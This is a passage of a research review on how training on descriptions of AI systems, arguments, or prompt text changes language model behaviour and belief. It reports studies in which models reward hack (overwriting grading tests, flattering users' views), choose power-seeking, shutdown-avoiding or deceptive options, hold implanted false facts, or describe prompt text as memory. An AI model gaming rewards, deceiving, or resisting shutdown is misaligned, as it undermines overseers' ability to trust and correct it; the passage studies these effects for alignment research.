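Later experiments used far more text that described either a real assistant by name or AI systems in general. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether training a model on documents about reward hacking could cause the behavior. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by writing code that overwrites the test used to grade it.

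The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents. One set described Claude as reward hacking whenever it could, and the other said it never did. Both sets discussed reward hacking in similar terms, but neither contained an example of it. After training models on one set or the other, the researchers gave them tasks that encouraged cutting corners, such as writing a positive and highly persuasive phone review from a list of specifications. The prompt also contained examples of other tasks done honestly. A separate model judged whether each reply was reward hacking.

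The largest model's reward hacking rate was 4.7% before training, 9.1% after training on the first set, and 3.5% after training on the second set instead. For Claude Haiku, a smaller model, the rates were 4.1%, 7.2%, and 2.9%. The other models followed the same pattern, except that one did not reward hack more after the first set and another did not reward hack less after the second.

The effect extended to other behaviour. The researchers next gave the Haiku models light training that rewarded only the format of their answers. The model trained on the first set of documents then agreed more often with users' political views, and the model trained on the second set agreed less often. The rate of attempts to overwrite a coding test rose from 0.02% to 0.09% after training on the first set.

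However, the documents about good behaviour also had an unwanted effect. The largest model's private notes showed reasoning about how to maximize reward in 0.5% of cases before training, 7.3% after the first set and 2.2% after the second. Hu and colleagues think the second set had this effect because some of its documents presented following the user's wishes as the best way to maximize reward. The model learned this motive along with the good behaviour. Similarly, documents in which an assistant spares animals because customers like it might teach a model to please customers.

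Hu and colleagues present these results as preliminary, and there are good reasons to be cautious. Some grading criteria, such as whether a description used pretentious language, were vague enough that an honest reply could meet them. More realistic post-training greatly weakened the effects. The models could also write notes before answering, so they may have written down a learned fact and then reasoned from it, which makes the task easier than the Pangolin test. When the models had to answer political questions directly, the documents still affected their answers after some kinds of post-training but not others.

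Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents of this kind to pretraining itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some of the models, about 1% of the training text was machine-written papers, news articles and stories about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions, each offering two actions, one of them misaligned. A misaligned action went against what the AI's developers or users wanted, usually to gain power, avoid shutdown or deceive someone. The researchers had created documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, and none for the rest. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

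| Pretraining text | Questions with related documents | Questions without related documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, even on questions about situations the documents did not cover, while documents about badly behaved AIs had a small effect and only on related questions. Removing ordinary discussion of AI from the training data also made the models behave better, which suggests that what people already write about AI affects models in the same way. The benefit of training on good examples survived post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on those examples chose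 the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

The models chose between two written options, and the researchers describe the models as well behind the frontier. Choosing the approved option on a test is also much closer to stating a view than to holding a value that guides choices. The experiment is still the strongest evidence here that training on descriptions of AI systems can change how a model answers when it plays the part of an AI system.

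### From behaviour back to identity

In all of these experiments, the models turned a description into behaviour. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model could do the reverse and work out from its own behaviour which chatbot it was. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained.

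The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots: Pangolin, which replied in German; Albatross, which gave only wrong yes-or-no answers; and Axolotl, which used words beginning with vowels. They then showed the model a conversation in which the assistant had replied in German and asked for its name. It called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and Axolotl, the next most common answer, less than 1% of the time.

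That result is less impressive than it looks, because the model already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before it saw any German. It also failed to identify the other two chatbots, and it became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of words beginning with vowels. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed on all three.

If stronger models can make this inference reliably, learning an unrelated habit could also change a model's values. For example, many training documents might describe an assistant that writes very short replies and avoids caged eggs. A model that later learns to write short replies might infer that it is this assistant and start avoiding caged eggs too. One success in six attempts is weak support for this, and the experiment did not test whether learning one trait would lead a model to adopt another.

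### Making later training easier

Descriptions can also affect how quickly a model learns from later training. In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a rising share of words beginning with vowels. The version that had already learned about Axolotl reached 50% after four rounds, while a version without the descriptions took seven. The descriptions may not explain the whole difference, because the second version had no earlier fine-tuning, and the researchers noticed that the first version's earlier fine-tuning had made its replies shorter.

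Berglund and colleagues found a much larger effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Their model wrote film reviews and received up to one point for a positive tone and ten points for writing in German, which nothing in the prompt suggested. After 500 training steps, a model that had learned about Pangolin was writing 88% of its reviews in German. A model trained on the same documents except those about Pangolin never discovered the extra reward. After this training, the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the habit no longer depended on the description that had led to it.

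Hu and colleagues saw something similar after giving their models further training that almost completely hid the effect of the documents. When they then rewarded both honest solutions and reward hacking, the models trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude went back to reasoning about reward much more often than the others.

So a document may affect a model more than its behaviour straight after training shows. Training a model on articles about an assistant that cares about animals might not change the menus it writes, but might help it learn faster from a few later demonstrations. None of these experiments tested this with a moral value.

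### How association produces true and false conclusions

It isn't clear how a learned description turns into behaviour. Meinke and Evans suggest that a model may combine facts while it is answering, or may already have drawn the conclusion during training. Imran and colleagues offer two explanations for the Pangolin result. The model may reason in hidden steps, from German replies to the description and then to the name. Alternatively, training may have made the internal representations of the name and the description so similar that anything that activates one also activates the other. Imran and colleagues point out that this kind of association alone should not be enough to answer a question such as which chatbot would not have written the replies.

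Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that association leads models to draw both correct and false conclusions from new facts. Suppose a model learns that Alice and Raul live in Paris and that Alice speaks French. It will probably conclude that Raul speaks French, which is reasonable. If it learns instead that Alice codes in Java, it may conclude without good reason that Raul does too.

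They tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The training data described people with invented names and paired each of five facts with one of five others. It gave both facts for a fifth of the people and only the first for the rest. The researchers then measured where each model ranked the missing fact among the possible answers, with 0 as the top position. When the pairs matched the real world, as with cities and their languages, the average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13. For invented pairs, such as professions with colours or cities with the wrong languages, it was between 0.15 and 4.55. Guessing among the five possible second facts would give an average of 2, and 17 of the 20 results for invented pairs were better than that. The models had learned most of the arbitrary connections, though less well than the real ones. As few as four people per pair with both facts were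 enough for a model to learn the connection.

The mathematical part of the paper explains why this might happen. Imagine that a model stores what it knows in a table of scores, and that nothing in the training data reveals Raul's language:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Speaks French | 1 | x |

Any value of x fits the training data, so which one the model learns depends on the training method, gradient descent. This method adjusts the weights in small steps and tends to find solutions that are small by some measure. If the model stores the table as a single matrix of weights, that measure is the sum of squares. Here the sum is 3 + x², which is lowest when x is 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul's language.

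Transformers, the networks behind large language models, instead use the product of two matrices. Gradient descent then favours a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values and tends to be low when the columns repeat one another. For this table, the square of the nuclear norm is 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|, which is lowest when x is 1. The model therefore fills the gap with 1, the same value as Alice's, and predicts that Raul speaks French. If the second row were "codes in Java", the model would fill the gap the same way, because the calculation doesn't represent whether living in Paris causes someone to speak French.

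The researchers' theorem gives a minimum for how strongly a model prefers the associated answer. If m people in each group appear with both facts and n appear with only the first, that answer outscores any other by at least √(m/n) or 1, whichever is smaller. For facts in the training data, the lead is at least 1. When a fifth of the people appear with both facts, m/n is 1/4 and the minimum is 0.5. A lower share weakens the preference, but it stays above zero as long as at least one person in the group appears with both. The proof covers only a network with a single attention layer and fixed attention, so the evidence for large models comes from the experiments.

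A model trained to hold a value could also associate that value with incidental details in the training text. If every article about an assistant that cares about animals also describes it as working in a hospital, the model might show that concern only when planning hospital meals, or it might treat every kitchen as a hospital kitchen. Varying the setting should weaken these accidental connections. Including Bentham's reasons does not by itself prevent them, because a model can associate his footnote's conclusion with horses, dogs and eighteenth-century prose as well as with the capacity to suffer.

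### Why an argument need not act as a self-description

Suppose we train one copy of a model on articles reporting that AI assistants give weight to animal suffering when they plan meals, and another copy on Bentham's footnote. We then ask both for a lunch menu.

Each copy answers by predicting what an assistant would write. The articles are direct evidence about what it would write because they describe how assistants handle such requests. The footnote doesn't mention assistants. Training on it makes the model better at predicting Bentham, and perhaps people who agree with him, but doesn't necessarily change how it predicts an assistant would respond. For the footnote to affect the menu, the model would have to connect a request for lunch with an argument about suffering, apply the argument to hens, and predict that the assistant would accept the conclusion and act on it.

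A description also has to be connected to the model to affect its behavior. Berglund and colleagues compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He won't look for the medication until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, an article about Claude should influence a model's behavior only if the model treats the name as its own, or if the prompt assigns it that name, as the Pangolin prompts did. An argument doesn't depend on a name, and it might extend to cases that no article describes, such as mousetraps. Constitutional documents are meant to combine description and argument by setting out an assistant's values along with the reasons for them.

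The experiments support one half of this distinction, because both Hu and colleagues and Tice and colleagues found that descriptions of AI systems changed how models behaved. But neither experiment separated descriptions from reasons. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* also explained why the AI had rejected the other option. Some of the reward-hacking documents made general claims, such as that reward hacking is the most efficient way to maximize reward. That claim is closer to a premise in an argument than to a description of Claude. The closest experiment about animals is in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026). It used documents that linked an assistant's identity with compassion and avoided explicit ethical arguments, but compared them with demonstrations rather than with arguments.

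Some indirect evidence suggests that arguments would have less effect. In the Pangolin test, the best accuracy fell when the model had to connect information from two documents instead of using just one, and Bentham's argument requires more connections than that. But recent models are better at this kind of reasoning, so the disadvantage may have shrunk.

The experiment on teachers suggests that the argument's claims about the world would have an effect most easily. The statements in that experiment were about the world, not about any AI, and they changed what the models wrote because the task was to write about people in the world. Similarly, a model trained on the claim that hens suffer might readily describe hens as suffering when someone asks about them, but the lunch menus it writes would still depend on how it expects an assistant to behave.

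## Which route lets a model draw more conclusions from the same information?

A model usually draws more conclusions from facts in its prompt than from the same facts after ordinary fine-tuning. The gap varies from narrow to very wide depending on the kind of conclusion, and developers can close it by adding conclusions to the training data. The closest comparisons use invented facts, so their results may not hold for moral arguments.

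### The same facts by both routes

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents in two ways. They either pasted the documents into the prompt before a question, or fine-tuned the model on them and asked the question alone. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than the wrong options. The people and creatures in the documents were invented, so the model could not have learned about them in pretraining.

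The largest test used a real-world hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects. The researchers replaced all the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so dogs might become "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The researchers spread the facts over 2,200 short articles and chose wrong options that were true of something else in the hierarchy, so that familiar word pairings would not reveal the answer. The paper shows its scores as charts, so the table describes them in words.

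| Test | Example | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals about invented celebrities | Learn that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, then say who directed it | Near zero | Near the maximum |
| Reversals with nonsense words | Learn that femp are more dangerous than glon, then compare glon with femp | Worse than the prompt | Noticeably better |
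| Syllogisms with nonsense words | Learn that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then relate troff to yomp | Somewhat above chance | Much better |
| Hierarchy, reworded facts | Recognize a fact from the articles in new words | Slightly worse than the prompt | Slightly better |
| Hierarchy, reversals and syllogisms | Learn that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, then conclude that gruds are rony | Above chance on reversals, but well below the prompt | Clearly better |
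| Hierarchy, held-out categories | Learn only which larger group a category belongs to, then infer everything else about it | Poor | Hardly better |

The near-zero score on celebrities is below the 25% that guessing among four names would give. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence, whatever the question, so the score partly reflects this bias as well as the missing knowledge.

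The held-out categories are the closest thing here to applying Bentham's principle to an unfamiliar animal, as when someone tells a model only that cuttlefish belong to the group of creatures that can suffer and expects it to work out the rest. The prompt barely helped with this kind of question. The nonsense words may have made it unusually hard, since the model also became much worse at using facts in its prompt when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

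The researchers did not always use the same data for both routes. With the largest datasets, they put only a randomly chosen eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts confused the model. The documents repeated many facts, but the sampling could still have left out a sentence needed to answer a question. The results also depended on model size. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the facts in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning.

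### Learning a task is different from drawing a conclusion

Earlier research had not found a consistent advantage for the prompt. Some studies had reported one, but they compared prompting very large models with fine-tuning much smaller ones. In one typical comparison, the prompted model had 175 billion weights and the fine-tuned one had 350 million. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) removed this difference in size by testing both routes on the same seven models, which had from 125 million to 30 billion weights.

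Mosbach and colleagues gave each model 16 labelled examples of a task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. They then tested it on sentences chosen so that shared words would suggest the wrong answer. With examples from one dataset, fine-tuning scored 12 percentage points higher than prompting in the model with 6.7 billion weights, 11 points higher in the one with 13 billion, and 2 points lower in the largest. Results varied greatly with the choice of examples, and the researchers concluded that the two routes generalize about equally well.

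These findings are compatible with the Gemini results because the models were learning different things. Mosbach's models learned a task from examples, while Gemini had to work out facts that no document stated. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that models can use much more in a prompt than labelled examples, including instructions and explanations. Fine-tuning can even be better for learning a pattern. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), it beat prompting when models had to learn the rules of an artificial language and were then tested on more strings from it.

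Demonstrations of an assistant leaving caged eggs off an order resemble Mosbach's labelled examples. Bentham's footnote is more like the documents about gruds, since its value is mostly in conclusions it does not state. Prompting should therefore have a bigger advantage over training for the footnote than for the demonstrations.

### Why learning that A is B may not teach that B is A

For the celebrity test in *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training sentences gave the description before the name, the model supplied the right name for 96.7% of new questions that gave the description. When the sentences gave the name first, the model could produce the description from the name 50.0% of the time, but it never produced the right name from the description. Given the description, it assigned the correct name no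 more probability than a random name from the training data. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that also saw other facts in both orders.

The loss that training reduces goes some way to explaining this. For a sentence that names A and then describes it as B, the loss is roughly

−log p(A) − log p(B | A)

To answer "Who is B?", the model must calculate p(A | B). Bayes' rule relates this to p(B | A), since p(A | B) = p(B | A) × p(A) / p(B), but a language model does not use the rule to update its answers. It calculates p(A | B) separately, starting from the words of B, and the loss has no term that rewards improving that calculation. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training may add information about B to the model's representation of A without adding information about A to its representation of B. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can look up either half from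 the other.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this by training models to fill in blanks, so that they sometimes had to predict A from B. Two versions of this method scored 86.4% and 45.0% on reversed questions about the celebrities, but both scores fell to zero when the researchers never blanked out A. Even in the successful models, the internal representations of a fact and its reversal remained far apart, as if the model had stored two separate facts, though the tests could not rule out a more complicated link between them. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) also greatly improved performance on reversed questions by training on text in both directions while keeping names intact.

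The problem seems to affect real knowledge as well. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what was in GPT-4's training data, so the cause is less certain than in the tests with invented people.

An essay on animals might say many times that fish can suffer. When a user asks which foods on a menu come from creatures that can suffer, the model has to get from the ability to suffer to fish, which reverses the order in the essay.

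### When other facts fill the gap

Fine-tuning did better on reversals in the animal hierarchy than on reversals of the isolated facts about celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues think that related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles might have to decide whether eagles are a type of bird. If it has also learned from other articles that eagles have wings, and wings usually go with birds, it can guess correctly without reversing the original statement.

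Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) later tested this explanation in *Latent learning* by training small models from scratch on a larger hierarchy and asking questions with 64 possible answers. The models did fairly well on reversals when the right answer resembled what they knew about similar things. Scores fell when the researchers drew the wrong options from the same branch of the hierarchy, so that they shared those resemblances. Some of the apparent reasoning was therefore probably association. Huang, Zhu and colleagues found, using invented pairs of facts, that association can also lead a model to false conclusions.

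Another test in *Latent learning* measured whether models could use a rule they had learned. Each model was trained on codebooks that replaced one set of symbols with another. For some symbols, the training data included the rule but no examples of its use. The model could recite the complete codebook from memory, and it could encode those symbols when the codebook was in its prompt, but without the codebook there it almost always failed. Performance became very good when the researchers added a system that always retrieved the right document and put it in the prompt. A search tool that found Bentham's footnote might likewise help a model that had learned the text but did not apply it to a fishing trip.

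### Adding the model's own conclusions to its training data

Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to combine the two routes. They gave a model each training sentence and asked for rephrasings and reversals. For example, it could turn "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". They then put the whole training set in a prompt and asked for everything that followed from one document in light of the others. They added this new text to the original documents, usually split it into single-sentence training examples, and fine-tuned Gemini on the result. At test time, the prompt contained only the question.

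This did as well as the prompt on the celebrity reversals and better on the nonsense reversals and syllogisms. In the hierarchy, it did better than the prompt on many tests, although the held-out categories remained very hard. It also improved answers to reworded versions of facts the articles stated outright, and it worked in the smaller Gemini model.

The added text only stated conclusions about the invented world that the original documents already implied. The method therefore relies on the model to reason from a prompt, and uses training to store the results. It doesn't show that a model reasons better about information it was fine-tuned on than about information in its prompt.

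Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found a similar pattern in another family of models, Qwen 2.5. For *New News*, they wrote 75 invented news items, each with five questions about its consequences. One item defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and a question asked for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with at least 3 billion weights usually answered well with the news in the prompt and poorly after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers then had the models write questions about each item and answer them with the news in the prompt. After fine-tuning on those questions and answers, the larger models did almost as well in mathematics and coding as they had with the news in the prompt, but the method helped less with news about discoveries, records and events.

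The benefit depended heavily on the layout of the training text. It almost disappeared when Park's team placed the news item before each question and answer. They think the news made the answer easy to predict, which left the model with little to learn. For example, suppose an answer has a probability of 0.1, which gives a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. If the news raises that probability to 0.9, the loss is only about 0.11, so training barely changes the weights.

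An essay usually gives its premises before its conclusion. If moral text follows the same order, a model trained on all of Bentham's footnote might learn little from its conclusion, because the preceding sentences already make it predictable. Training on the conclusion separately could teach it better, but a model that saw only the conclusion would not see how the reasons support it.

### Reasoning from memory

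Someone has to decide in advance which conclusions to add to the training data. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) compared this approach with teaching a model to reason when it is asked a question. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two invented hierarchies and added conclusions for only one. The model did no better on the other hierarchy than after ordinary fine-tuning, so training on added conclusions had not taught it to draw conclusions from facts in general.

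The researchers trained another copy to recall relevant facts and write out its reasoning before answering, and rewarded it for correct answers about the first hierarchy. This copy also improved on the second hierarchy, and it did about as well on syllogisms as a model with the facts in its prompt. By writing down what it remembered, it in effect put the premises back into its context.

Pure reversals remained difficult. When asked which invented person was a free diver who had swum with the Kraken, the model recalled names one at a time and checked whether the facts it had learned about each person matched. This can work because going from a name to a description follows the order of the training text, but the model has to recall the right name and then check it correctly. Chaudhry and colleagues found that this model did better than a fine-tuned model that answered directly, but much worse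 than a model with the facts in its prompt. Giving the model that answered directly 16 attempts did not improve its accuracy.

Many recent models reason at length before answering, so the gap may be smaller for them than the 2025 comparison found. But Chaudhry's model needed special training to search its memory this way, and its reward depended on factual questions with agreed answers, which moral questions often don't have.

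### From "fish can suffer" to fish farming

No study seems to have repeated the Gemini comparison with moral premises. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating moral reasoning, reports that few benchmarks directly test whether models can apply moral principles to particular cases. *MoVa* (2025) compares the two routes on moral material, but its task was to label the values a text expresses, such as fairness, which is different from working out what those values require. On texts from new sources, its prompting method did best in 12 of 20 comparisons, even against a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on 30,000 examples. However, the two routes did not use the same data.

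As a hypothetical example, suppose one document says that anything that can suffer has a moral claim, and another says that fish can suffer. A user asks whether it is acceptable to farm salmon in crowded pens.

With both documents in the prompt, a capable model should easily conclude that fish have a moral claim, since this takes only a short syllogism of the kind Gemini handled well. To judge the farm, the model also has to know whether crowding makes salmon suffer, and to weigh any suffering against cheaper food and people's jobs. The documents don't settle either point. Even if the model condemns the farm, it may only be adopting the view the documents suggest.

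After ordinary fine-tuning on the same two documents, the model has to recall both premises with nothing in the prompt pointing to them. The wording of the question helps a little because it follows the same order as the documents, which go from fish to suffering and from suffering to a moral claim. If the user had asked which farmed creatures have a moral claim, the model would have to work backwards through both. A model that writes out its reasoning might recall the premises one at a time, but one that answers immediately could easily treat the question as one about food prices.

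With real fish rather than gruds, however, a large model may reach the expected verdict without combining the two premises, because it has probably read many discussions of fish, pain and farming. The same associations could also make it overgeneralize. For example, it might decide that oysters have a moral claim because they appear on menus with fish, although neither document says that oysters can suffer.

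A developer could instead put both documents in a prompt, ask a model what follows, and train on the answers. These might include "fish have a moral claim" and "creatures with a moral claim include fish", which would cover questions asked from either direction. A verdict on the farm would be harder to produce reliably. The model might write that opinions differ, or that cheap protein matters more, and fine-tuning would then teach that view. The researchers could check each conclusion about gruds by logic, but the developer would have to decide which moral conclusions about salmon to accept before training on them. Judging by Chaudhry's second hierarchy, training on sentences about fish farms might also not affect the answer to a later question about mousetraps.

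## Which route produces beliefs that withstand challenge?

Fine-tuning on many varied documents usually produces sturdier beliefs than prompting does. A claim in the prompt can affect a model's answers almost as widely, but the model often drops it when told to think again. This evidence comes from experiments with false facts, where researchers can compare the model's answers with the right answer as well as with what it said before they intervened, whereas for a moral view they may have only its earlier answers.

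Slocum and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They measured belief depth, which is how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary pretraining. Their three kinds of test examined whether the model uses the claim in other tasks, whether the claim withstands challenge, and how the model represents it internally.

### Implanting a false fact by prompt and by training

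The researchers wrote 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility and implanted them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model.

| Grade | Facts | Example | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | 5 | Assad's forces crushed the Syrian uprising of December 2024 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022 | Reports of the real result |
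| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs its own cracks by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |

For the prompt route, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts, making each as convincing as it could. The researchers reported results for the prompt that produced the strongest belief.

For the training route, the researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), fine-tuning the model on many machine-written documents that all treat a claim as true. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model turned this into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and started every synthetic document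 with a tag, which the model received as input but was not trained to produce. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations.

Prompting used a single system prompt, while SDF used about 20 million tokens of text. Prompting still did worse than SDF when the prompt included 20 sample exchanges, eight of which affirmed the false fact. The researchers also tried editing selected weights directly, but this did poorly on almost every test.

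Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Variety mattered more than the apparent credibility of the sources. When the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but used more kinds, answers to direct questions hardly changed, while answers to indirect questions improved greatly. Plain expository text worked less well than documents with a setting and a format. Bentham's footnote is a few hundred words of exposition, so training on paraphrases of it might teach a model to state his view without applying it widely.

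### Where prompted beliefs collapse

One of the false facts was the earlier example of baking cakes at 450 °F. Besides the smart-oven code, the tests of how far this belief spread included advising on bakery kitchen safety and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens would wear out sooner. Claude 4 Sonnet classified each answer as fitting the false world or the real one, and the researchers excluded answers that did not clearly fit either. The table describes most of the scores in words because they appear only in charts.

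| Test | Fact in the prompt | Fact implanted by SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks that depend on the fact | The model usually used it, unless it was egregious | The same |
| Questions about its consequences, and rough estimates | The model often used it | The model often used it |
| A warning that the model's training included something false | Belief fell substantially | Belief fell slightly |
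| A request to find what is false in a text stating the fact | Belief was fragile | The model usually missed the error, unless the fact was egregious |
| Four rounds of debate with another model | The model often gave up the fact | The model mostly defended it |

In the Kansas example, the warning told both models to answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model correctly replied that voters had defeated the amendment, but the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%. When asked to find the error in a passage written by a model with false beliefs, the prompted model again gave the real result, while the SDF model quibbled over whether courts were still blocking an abortion ban. In the debate, the prompted model eventually admitted that its story was "indeed problematic", while the SDF model explained away every objection.

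SDF worked less well on egregiously false facts. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Before any training, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to each false answer in a two-way choice. On most tests, this probability predicted about 60% of the variation in how well the facts took hold, and predicted it better than the model's own plausibility ratings did.

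More reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it question its own knowledge while reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens. In at most 10% of cases, it changed its position partway through its reasoning. They suspect existing training methods don't teach models to question what they firmly believe. Recent models can reason for much longer, so this result may not hold for them.

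Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompt never changed the underlying belief. The warning is a slightly unfair test of that, because it told the model to answer according to what it believed and not what it had been taught. A model with the false claim in its prompt could easily take this as permission to ignore the claim. The debate is better evidence because the opponent raised objections and gave no such permission, and the prompted models still often abandoned the claim.

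### Believing, pretending and meeting new evidence

A model that stands by a false claim might only be pretending to believe it. To check, the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true. It kept up the pretense well on simple questions but poorly when they also told it to examine its reasoning. They then created situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. The pretending model endorsed the false fact much less often than the SDF model did, both for subtle facts and for those about events before the end of its training data. The SDF model therefore behaved less like a model that was only pretending.

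Training can also teach a model to play a role, as Sturgeon and colleagues found with historical figures. Slocum's team fine-tuned a model on conversations with a system prompt stating that a claim was false but that the assistant must pretend it was true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer endorsed the claim. By contrast, labelling each document as false weakened only egregious beliefs. Similarly, training a model on replies by an assistant playing an animal campaigner might change its weights but leave its usual moral views unchanged.

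SDF beliefs were also less secure against new evidence than against argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the real facts, the SDF models' belief in the false ones dropped substantially. But when the search gave an unmodified model the false account, its answers moved towards the false fact about as much, on most kinds of fact. Because a convincing web page can also shift a model's answers about what it really knows, the drop does not make an implanted belief unusually shallow by the definition of belief depth.

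The same text had the least influence as a system prompt, more as a statement by the user, and the most as a search result. A prompted belief might therefore be stronger if the model found the claim while doing research. The experiments don't show whether the belief would also be more likely to survive a debate.

### Reading truth from a model's activations

Behaviour alone may not reveal whether a model treats a claim as true. Researchers therefore also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as the model processes text. A linear truth probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability:

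p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations at the end of a statement, w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. To train the probe, researchers feed the model statements they know to be true or false, then adjust w and b until the probe separates the true statements from the false ones. The model doesn't change. The probe gives an 88% probability that a statement is true if w · h + b is 2, and a 12% probability if it is −2.

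Slocum and colleagues trained their probes on 200 statements that assign real people, companies and other things to categories. They checked that the probes worked on other simple statements, then applied them to the implanted facts. They counted a success only when a probe classed the false answer as true and the correct answer as false.

By this test, prompting did about as well as SDF on all but the egregious facts. The probes classed the prompted claims as true even though prompted models soon abandoned them under challenge. When the researchers added the warning about false training, the probe readings also fell, more for prompted facts than for SDF facts. The probes were probably measuring what the model treated as true at that moment, which may differ from what it would say after a challenge.

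A stricter test looked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 true facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected the prompted falsehoods and most of those implanted by SDF. They missed all five SDF falsehoods about events after the model's training data and three of the five about events before it.

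A probe that picks out a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. When the researchers examined what one probe relied on, they found features for false claims and hypothetical scenarios, but also features for things being normal or unsurprising. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have been detecting how the documents presented the fact. Including true facts implanted in the same way helps control for this, but can't remove every difference in wording.

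A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that correlates with truth in the researchers' examples, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. If a probe fails, the activations might still contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

### A model trained to believe its prompt

The evidence so far suggests that prompted beliefs are shallow, but their depth depends partly on how the model learned to treat prompts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact given in its prompt.

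Each training example put a fact inside a labelled tag in the system prompt, followed by a document that assumed the fact was true. The model learned to predict the document but not the tag. The researchers also included true facts, ordinary questions with no tag, and questions unrelated to the tagged fact, so that the model would otherwise behave normally. They then tested it on false facts absent from training.

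An answer counted as belief only if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt as the source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, belief in unseen facts rose from 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in training facts therefore added about 0.1. (An appendix gives 0.54 after 100 facts for answers that never cite the prompt, so the higher figures may include some answers that do.)

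Part of this increase came from a change in how the model presents a claim. In a smaller test, the original model went along with the tagged fact 30% of the time, but only 8% of the time without saying where the fact came from. One model learned in training to describe text in its prompt as something it remembered. Its prompt said that Bill Gates had founded Apple in 1995, and when asked the company's age, it reasoned, "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates", and answered 28 years.

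The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which may have made the test easier. Belief without citing the prompt started lower on false claims from two public datasets, at about 0.16 after 100 training facts, and rose to about 0.6 after 4,000.

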